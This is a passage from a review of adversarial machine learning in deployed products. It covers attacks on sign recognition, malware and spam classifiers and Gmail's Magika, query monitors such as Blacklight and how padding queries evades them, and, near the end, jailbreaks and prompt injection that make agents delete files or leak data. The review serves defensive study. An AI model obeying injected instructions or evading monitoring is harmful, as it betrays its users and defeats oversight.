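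| Anything that fools the model | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An inconspicuous change often helps an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an obvious change could also work in the cases considered. People watching a pirated boxing match, for instance, want the attacker to succeed and will put up with odd cropping.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that papers on defences used to motivate their work, and usually found an easier attack. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate prevents both the software and the reviewer from reading it. An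 impostor at a guarded checkpoint would rather wear a good mask that also fools the guard than glasses that fool only the camera.

The simplest attack they described is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier. It raised the error rate of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on unaltered pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%, which cut the average number of pictures an attacker would need from about 21 to about 8.

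They also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained, using changes that were not limited by the perturbation budget but left the digit readable. Altering only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the network.

### Is small-budget robustness a necessary first step?

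Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to score, and had hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that small changes should come first. Resistance to cropping and drawn lines is just as necessary, and attackers are more likely to try those. Gilmer and colleagues added that the best solutions to the toy problem had been trained directly on it and did not seem to generalise. Later evidence is more favourable, since the robustness of Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network carried over to other ℓp norms, though not necessarily to cropping or drawn lines.

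Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the rest of the team about the attack that leaves the input unchanged. He argued that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters for security, and that FGSM finds errors very reliably on most undefended models. He suggested choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present.

In Mądry's CIFAR-10 results, PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD attack by 42.3 points. The robust network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of all inputs. Few products face that many attacks, although a company might choose the robust network at a much lower attack rate if a successful attack did far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

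### Full access to a working product

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who wrote *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), had full access to machine learning software that their own organisation had deployed to millions of users. Most of them worked at Microsoft Research. They don't name the product.

Attacks on the system often exploited weaknesses in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. One model might fail to stop an invalid input, so that the next received data it was never meant to handle. For example, if a model that finds faces in photographs passes on a picture of a lamp, the model that identifies the faces may still return somebody's name. Such behaviour can reveal how the system works and help an attacker find better inputs, and a malicious input can compromise the whole system. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix faults in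 the code that combines their outputs.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's weights. The researchers recommended that systems stop responding after several wrong inputs. In video, objects designed to fool a network did so in some frames but not others, so unstable predictions could indicate an attack.

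Evtimov and colleagues based their advice on the work factor, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security. A designer usually can't make an attack impossible but can make it take more effort than it is worth. They concluded that the adversarial examples most papers study are not a significant concern for deployed systems, and that cruder attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. They published no success rates, so outsiders can't check how rarely a first attempt worked. But they had seen how a large product worked from the inside, which few academic researchers had.

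### Looking for gradient attacks by real criminals

Apruzzese and colleagues searched for adversarial examples that criminals had used. A public database with more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The researchers then obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and sends pages it is unsure about to human analysts.

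In July 2022 the phishing detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most commonly imitated domains. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some combined several. The most common was changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

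Nobody can tell from a picture alone how its maker chose the changes, and Apruzzese and colleagues said they couldn't be certain that no gradients were involved. In their slides for a 2023 conference, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a strong gradient attack is designed to produce a confident wrong answer. Any page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would have been left out. The study is therefore good evidence that criminals use simple tricks with some success, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones.

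There are still no known cases. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues in saying that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection. Partly for this reason, it recommends against costly defences.

That recommendation is risky because an attacker may be able to exploit the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Square Attack does something similar with images. These attacks need more attempts than gradient-based ones but no access to the model's weights.

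### A contest won with 320 queries

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a phishing probability below 10%. According to the winning team's account on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, each altered page also had to look identical to the original on screen. Participants could send pages to the detectors and see the probabilities, but knew nothing about how the detectors worked.

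Four teams fooled every detector with every page, and the contest ranked them by fewest queries. Two Kaspersky scientists won with 320, and the other teams used 343, 608 and 9,982. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of HTML.

Researchers usually rate black-box attacks by how many queries they use, and the winning attack used the fewest. But the winners finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed participant, working alone, finished on day 12. The fourth team used thousands of queries, but it probably automated them and spent little human effort on them. An attacker who can query a detector freely would probably prefer the fourth team's method to the winners'.

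A similar malware contest in 2020 had separate prizes for defence and attack. The winning defence, which included a layer designed to anticipate attackers who probe it with queries, stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

### The economics of attack and defence

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include costs, because a rational attacker chooses the cheapest attack that works, and only if it is profitable. Suppose a phishing gang expects to earn $1,000 from a page. Blurring the logo would cost $10 of its time, and a gradient attack would cost $500. Making the gradient attack ten times as expensive would not affect the gang while blurring still works. If the defender first learns to recognise blurred logos, the gradient attack becomes the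 cheapest option, and the same increase would stop the gang because the attack would cost $5,000, more than the page would earn.

Facebook's layered spam detection exploits such costs. Each spam post earns very little, so professional spammers must post in bulk, usually with automation, which makes them conspicuous before any classifier examines the content. A spammer who carefully imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch but seldom makes enough money to justify the effort. The layers also share information, so Facebook can lower an account's posting limit when it looks suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it.

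This protection is weaker where one success is worth a lot, as with a fraudulent bank transfer. The same difference lay behind an exchange on Twitter in July 2022 between Battista Biggio and two people at the security company Sophos. Joshua Saxe, its chief scientist for AI, wrote that robustness to adversarial examples was not a first priority for his team. Konstantin Berlin, its head of AI, added that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks that share no recognisable trace. He bet that if criminals used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours.

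Biggio replied that his group had never expected to bypass a complete antivirus product and had wanted to show that some approaches, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both arguments had merit, because Berlin was talking about attacks at scale while many research papers are about a single subtle attack.

A company's decision not to invest in a defence is also an imperfect guide to the risk. If ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, the detector's maker often loses little, because its contract usually protects it from liability. The maker may therefore spend less on robustness than its customers want.

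Researchers had mostly ignored such questions. Among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five tested a deployed system. Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none of the cost measurements included human effort.

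### What practitioners said

Surveys found little demand for the defences that researchers were building. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems, according to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Participants worried most about poisoning of the training data. The sample had no start-ups and many security-sensitive organisations, so other companies were probably even less prepared.

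*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from the previous six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 practitioners for a 2021 study and found little awareness of the threats. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, and Apruzzese and colleagues used "Why do so?", a phrase from that study's title, to sum up the general response.

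These surveys help explain why companies adopted few defences, but they are weak evidence about the size of the threat. People who have never thought about an attack are poor judges of how likely it is, and may not recognise one when it happens. Experts could also overestimate the threat. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of anything near that share in the incident database they searched in August 2022.

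In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. Asking what an attacker could access in a particular company is more informative than asking whether its staff are worried.

### Were defences judged too harshly?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) went further in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that unrealistic threat models had held back useful defences. They said researchers could publish attacks that assumed almost any access, while a defence had to be nearly perfect and work inside the model. All 31 defences against evasion listed in IBM's open-source library for testing AI security either changed the model or filtered its inputs.

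Their example of a generous threat model was a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to read a patient's record without triggering a model that flags unusual access. The employee makes extra requests as cover. When the employee had full knowledge of the model and of everyone's requests, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the cover requests 100% of the time. When the employee had 30% of the access log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%.

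Even 30% is a lot, because an average week's log had 82,498 entries and the employee would need to know about 24,700 of them. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 entries. They also questioned how a doctor or nurse would obtain the detection model. IT staff might have access to it but could probably bypass it altogether.

Eykholt and colleagues' evidence that reviewers were unfair to defences is less convincing. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023, but didn't report how many of each the conferences had rejected. They also cited a defence that ICLR rejected in 2020 after a reviewer called it a clever version of gradient masking without presenting an attack that broke it. The reviewer's suspicion was reasonable, given that re-tests had found 30 of 32 published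 defences weaker than reported. Eykholt and colleagues are more convincing when they ask reviewers to accept defences with narrower claims, a request Carlini had also made.

### Monitoring queries

Eykholt and colleagues wanted researchers to consider defences outside the model, and tested one that tries to detect an attacker searching for an adversarial example. Black-box attacks usually send a long series of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner, had proposed detecting this pattern. *Blacklight* (2020) compares queries quickly by giving each one a compact fingerprint, and raises an alarm when fingerprints match too closely. The paper reported that the system often detected attacks after a handful of queries, when the attacks needed several thousand to succeed.

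Eykholt and colleagues tried Blacklight with a memory of the last 50 queries on two CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. On the adversarially trained network, PGD needed 21 queries on average and Square Attack needed 72. With monitoring, an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network before Blacklight noticed:

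| Network | PGD runs caught, out of 100 | Square Attack runs caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59 | 76 |
| Adversarially trained | 93 | 87 |

Adversarial training helped the monitor by forcing the attacker to search for longer. Without this training, PGD often fooled the network in the first round, before the monitor had anything suspicious to compare. A robustness gain that looks modest on a benchmark could therefore be more useful in a system that watches for repeated attempts.

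However, the PGD figures are for an odd attacker, who needs the network's gradients but gets them through a service that monitors every request. An attacker with the weights could run PGD on a private copy and send only the finished image. The Square Attack results better show how effective monitoring can be.

The attackers then tried to hide by sending randomly chosen harmless pictures between the rounds of their attack. Against the adversarially trained network, this made PGD harder to catch:

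| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | PGD runs caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 35 | 75 |

Eykholt and colleagues report that attackers succeeded almost every time with gaps longer than 35 rounds, because a long enough gap pushes the earlier queries out of the monitor's memory. They point out that the attacker has to guess how long the gap should be and send extra queries, which also gives the defender time to react. In this experiment, though, PGD took about seven rounds without monitoring, so gaps of 50 harmless pictures would add only about 300 queries. The same method would take far more queries against a monitor that stored a million of them.

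An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, so the monitor has to compare each query with those of all users. This could cause false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found none when they ran Blacklight on three test sets containing 132,467 pictures and voice commands in total. But near-duplicates are probably more common in real use, since people may upload the same photograph twice or take several of one scene.

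A monitor that flags looser matches catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analysed this trade-off mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rate. The same team had also designed attacks to get past such monitors and concluded in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that the defences still fell short. Monitoring also does little against an attacker who uses varied, harmless-looking queries to train a substitute model. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged this gap but did not address it.

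### The case for a fully informed attacker

The history of query monitoring supports the assumption that attackers know the defence, which critics wanted to relax. Attackers could evade a monitor without gradients or stolen code if they suspected it existed and made a guess about its memory. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A company may use the same model for years while attackers learn about it from leaks, former employees or trial and error.

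One anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper argued that researchers can reasonably claim a defence works against attackers who can only send queries, but should not rely on attackers not knowing what the defence does. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defences should ideally withstand fully informed attackers, but objected to reviewers rejecting a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge. In 2011, Huang and colleagues had similarly advised designers to keep few secrets, but warned that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a threat model too pessimistic.

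An evaluation can report results both for attackers who take no precautions and for attackers who know how the defence is configured. In Eykholt and colleagues' setup, Blacklight caught 93 of 100 PGD runs when the attacker took no precautions, but it would catch almost none if the attacker knew how long its memory was. A company would need both figures to decide whether to run Blacklight and how much to spend on a longer memory.

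## 2016 to 2026: attacks and defences tested on deployed systems

Few researchers have tested attacks on products that people use. Those who did usually took an attack that worked on a model on its own and checked whether it also worked on the whole product. Their results on cars, mail filters and malware detectors are the most direct evidence of how robustness research applies to deployed systems.

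### Printed glasses and stop-sign stickers

Attackers usually can't edit a camera's images, so they have to alter physical objects instead. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with adversarial patterns printed on eyeglass frames. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, noted that the glasses had worked with little variation in pose, distance or lighting. They wanted an attack on road signs, which a moving car's camera captures from many distances and angles.

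Their attack looks for the change δ to a stop sign that minimises:

λ × ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of loss(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

The mask M limits the change to certain parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for a chosen wrong label t over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, including photographs from different distances and angles. Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to match each picture. Averaging over the pictures makes one pattern work in many conditions, much as averaging over random draws defeats a randomised defence.

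To design the mask, the researchers first let the attack alter any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes. They then placed black and white stickers, which resembled graffiti, where the changes had concentrated. In a white-box test, the stickers made a classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built this classifier themselves rather than using a product, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign.

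A car's vision system has to detect a sign before it can classify it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons. Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier's input varied less than a car's would. The classifier also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64. Because a detector draws imprecise boxes around objects, the pattern's position within the box keeps changing.

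The stickers were not designed to fool detectors, so this was a weak test of detectors. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. The stop-sign team showed one within a year by adapting its attack to YOLO.

### Four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, then tested such attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. They chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector: the stop-sign team's from 2018, one by Zhao and colleagues from 2019 and one by Jia and colleagues from 2022.

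The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car at 5 mph across the roof of a car park, towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, and checked whether the car displayed the sign when it should. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. They ran each one three times.

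The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer, mostly between research models. Jia and colleagues had fooled one commercial car in their own paper, but their attack failed on all four cars in this test.

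Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't public. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original target models, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. Three failures in three runs could still be luck, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, but 84 failures in 84 runs are much harder to explain that way.

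### What a car remembers

Cars process video, so an attack has to keep working as the car approaches. Many vision systems include a tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame and typically retains it for up to three seconds after it is last detected. A sticker that hides a traffic sign for half a second therefore has little effect.

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where it had been. The three cars behaved as if the sign were still there, apparently because they store a sign's type and position until they pass it.

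This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car sees a sign for five seconds and needs one second to memorise it. If an attack fools the detector with probability x in each second, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = x⁵

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)⁵

At x = 0.5, the chances are 3% and 97%. Earlier papers averaged success over all frames, which would give both attacks a score of 50%.

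Wang and colleagues used a more general version of these formulas to re-score the three hiding attacks. They measured each attack on printed stop signs up to 30 metres away, with full access to the detector, and estimated how often it would succeed against a car with memory at ordinary road speeds:

| Hiding attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
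|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign team (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stop-sign team's attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

These estimates probably make cars look too safe. They count a hiding attack as a failure even if the car first detects the sign from 5 metres away, when a driver at 30 mph has less than half a second to react. They also multiply the probabilities as if each second were independent, although a sticker that fools a detector in one second will probably fool it in the next. In the tests on real cars, every combination either always failed or always succeeded.

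Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the attacks fooled had memory. The stickers may have transferred badly to the cars' own detectors. The low test speed also helped the cars, at least those with memory, by giving them many more chances to detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph.

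The tests didn't cover fake signs, which could be the greater danger. Zhao and colleagues had also designed an attack that makes a sign appear where there is none. Wang and colleagues used research detectors that the attacker had no access to, and estimated that this attack would succeed 64.2% of the time against a car with memory, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides a real sign.

The same arithmetic applies to defences. If adversarial training lowered x from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of hiding a sign for all five seconds would fall from 59% to 17%, but the chance of faking one would stay above 99%. A modest gain in the robustness of a model tested alone could therefore make a large difference in a product or almost none, depending on whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or fake one.

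### Cylance, Proofpoint and Kaspersky

Researchers have evaded models in security products more easily, often because they could get information from the product itself. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks on machine learning. One was the 2019 bypass of the antivirus product Cylance. Ashkenazy and Zini, of Skylight Cyber, reverse-engineered the product and found a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. When they inserted text from the whitelist into malicious files, the detector rated the files as harmless.

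Raff and colleagues point out that this was the good-word attack, which Lowd and Meek had described for spam filters in 2005. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it, so its maker can't rely on secrecy. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case.

Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. According to Eykholt and colleagues' 2024 critique of threat models, the researchers sent large numbers of emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and used the copy to design emails that evaded the original. Papernot's group had attacked hosted services in the same way in 2016, but trained its copies using only the labels the services returned.

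Raff and colleagues rate the Proofpoint attack as low-risk because it didn't affect other parts of the detection system. They base this on Proofpoint's own response, and nobody outside the company has published a test of the whole system.

Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. They assumed a cloud service in which the user's computer extracts a file's features and uploads only those. An attacker can submit many files this way and train a substitute model on the verdicts. Malware altered to fool the substitute also evaded the detector.

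Researchers carried out all three attacks, and none required a break-in. Eykholt and colleagues argue that Proofpoint and Kaspersky made reconnaissance too easy by answering unlimited queries, and that the published accounts didn't discuss monitoring or logging those queries as a defence. Monitoring would not have protected Cylance, because its attackers had the product on their own computer.

### Gmail's file classifier

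The most complete public test of both an attack and a defence on a product concerns Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, examines Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then uses Magika and other tools to choose a suitable scanner for each file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner.

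Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on this part of Gmail.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Use the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's answer.
2. Try many replacement values for them.
3. Keep the replacement that makes the correct file type least likely.

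The researchers tested 1,130 files of 113 types. When they ignored whether an altered file would still open, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They then restricted the attack to bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF. On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time, and with more bytes the attack always succeeded.

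Those figures are for fooling Magika alone, and getting malware through Gmail took more work. Gmail blocks files whose names end in .exe and sends those ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. With Gmail's permission, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, altered it to fool Magika and the older file-type tools, and removed the .pdf ending. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some systems the recipient would have to add the ending back. This shows that the attack can work against the whole product, but one example can't show how often it would succeed.

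To defend Gmail, the researchers considered a private version of Magika whose weights the attacker doesn't have. They assumed that the attacker knows the method, has similar training data and can train many substitute models. They tried several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a new random start | Changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time with one substitute, and far more often with several |
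| Keep secret which parts of a file the model reads | With enough substitutes, success rose above 90% |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private model's | Helped against one substitute, but much less against several |
| Adversarial training | Stopped small changes, but lost accuracy and failed against larger ones |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | Changing 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time, even with 512 substitutes |

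Before the model processes a file, the last defence splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and puts each through one round of the AES cipher with a secret key. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled blocks. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing a byte will alter the model's input. More rounds would hide more but also make file types harder to recognise. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

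Google deployed this defence in Gmail, which shows that a robustness gain can reach a product. The improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, because the 90% success rate at 13 bytes was for an attacker with the exact weights, while the 20% rate at 50 bytes was for one without them. Part of the gain came from no longer using the public weights. However, some of the remaining 20% may be ordinary mistakes, because changing many bytes at random also causes the model to make errors.

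The defence doesn't make the model robust in the sense that Mądry's group meant. An attacker who had the weights and the key, or who could send enough queries, could still succeed. The researchers only wanted to make Magika strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, which is a reasonable goal for a product.

Adversarial training did worse, at least in the version the researchers tried. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99% without it, 97% with training against 10-byte changes and below 90% with training against 15-byte changes. When the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, the attack's success rate approached 100%. The researchers considered even a small loss of accuracy unacceptable for a service with so many users, so they dropped the method.

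However, they had generated the training examples against the fixed public model, not against the private model as it learned. Mądry's method generates them against the model being trained, so this was a limited test of adversarial training. With that method, accuracy might have fallen just as much, but the private model might have resisted attacks better.

### Network intrusion detection

Attackers of network intrusion detection systems, which look for malicious traffic, have much less information. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and judged most of them impractical. Intrusion detection systems send alerts to a company's security staff, so an outsider can't query one and see its answer. The attacker usually doesn't know which traffic features the system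 measures either.

Even an attacker who knew the features couldn't change them as freely as the pixels in an image. Some features describe the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Others are linked, so making a connection last longer also changes the gaps between its packets. The altered traffic must also still cross the network and work as an attack.

elShehaby and Matrawy found three more realistic approaches, each with a drawback:

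- **Random padding:** Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added up to 100 random bytes to packets. This needs no knowledge of the system but can make the traffic easier to detect.
- **Indirect clues:** Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred the system's behaviour from signs such as response times, which also vary for unrelated reasons.
- **A substitute model:** Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained their own detector, but assumed that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

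elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether routine retraining helps. They built three detectors, attacked them with full knowledge of the models and retrained them daily on ordinary data. The attacks greatly reduced accuracy on the first day. After one day's retraining, attacks computed from the old gradients left accuracy above 90%.

That result is encouraging but may not hold against a more careful attacker, because the intrusion detectors were not tested against attacks built using several substitute models. In the Gmail study, retraining also weakened attacks made for a single model, but attackers recovered most of their success by training several substitutes.

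The same two researchers' *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* compares about 2,200 configurations. With the largest input changes the researchers allowed, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a small neural network with one hidden layer and 30 features. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper networks with 123 features, even after adversarial training. The researchers conclude that a simple design can replace resource-intensive defences.

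The comparison doesn't support that conclusion well. They attribute part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking, and every attack they used depends on gradients. A transferred attack could do much better, as with defensive distillation. They also didn't report results for adversarial training on the small network, and that combination might have been better still.

Neither paper tested a commercial intrusion detector. The argument that outsiders can't query such systems is persuasive, but it is about how hard an attack is to prepare. It provides little evidence of how well a product would resist an attacker with inside help.

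### A tax fraud worth $77 million

The clearest crime among these cases was a fraud against China's tax system, which used face recognition to verify people's identities. According to Eykholt and colleagues, starting in 2018, two fraudsters used a deepfake app to animate high-definition photographs of other people. They used a modified phone to feed these videos, in place of its camera's images, to the software that checks whether a face is real and whose it is. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million.

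This was an evasion attack with almost no access to the model. Eykholt and colleagues call it closer to brute force, since the app apparently allowed the fraudsters unlimited attempts. Training the recognition model against small changes to pixels would probably not have stopped them, because the attack relied on the model recognising the stolen face correctly. The weakness was that the system accepted whatever the phone sent. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

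Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, and this is the only one in which criminals evaded a model. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### When robust training is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues also worked out when a company should accept a less accurate model in return for robustness. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that robust training costs and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors under attack than usual. If all errors are equally costly, robust training breaks even when:

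p × A = z

For a model that is 95% accurate and is attacked on 1% of its inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes:

k × p × (A − z) = (1 − p) × z

In the Gmail study, adversarial training against 10-byte changes reduced accuracy from 99% to 97%. If missing an attack were as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the training would prevent as much harm as it caused if about one file in 50 were an attack. If missing an attack were 100 times as harmful, about one file in 4,850 would be enough. These estimates assume that the training works, but attackers could defeat Google's version by changing more bytes.

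Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models yet, especially given the computation needed for training. They say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems too high as a general figure, since the standard seven-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about eight times as much. The extra computation also matters less when a company uses the trained model to make billions of predictions.

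They recommend cheaper measures first, such as limiting who can query a model, retraining it regularly and having people check a random sample of its decisions. These checks would also let the company estimate p. They make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that supply models for other companies' software, and products that attackers can take apart, such as Cylance's.

Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical in most settings, because someone who can steal a model can usually do more damage in simpler ways. Gmail is an exception, because attackers could legally download the weights. A company that releases a model and relies on it for security should expect white-box attacks.

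There is very little evidence that robust training has made any product safer. Raff and colleagues say that robust machine learning was reportedly part of the response to the Cylance bypass, but give no details of the method or its effect. Google tried a form of adversarial training for Gmail and rejected it. Security companies have little reason to publish how they train their models, so other companies may use robust training without saying so.

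## 2023 to 2026: the same cycle with language models

Language models gave attackers new goals. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for building a bomb. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. An agent that obeys the hidden instructions might delete files or send private data to the attacker.

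Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it looks up as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Only markers in the text separate these parts, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The model processes all the parts the same way and has to learn which instructions to follow.

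### No natural budget and no exact definition of success

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's problem for any model f and input x as:

maximise d(f(x), f(x′)), subject to x′ being in C(x)

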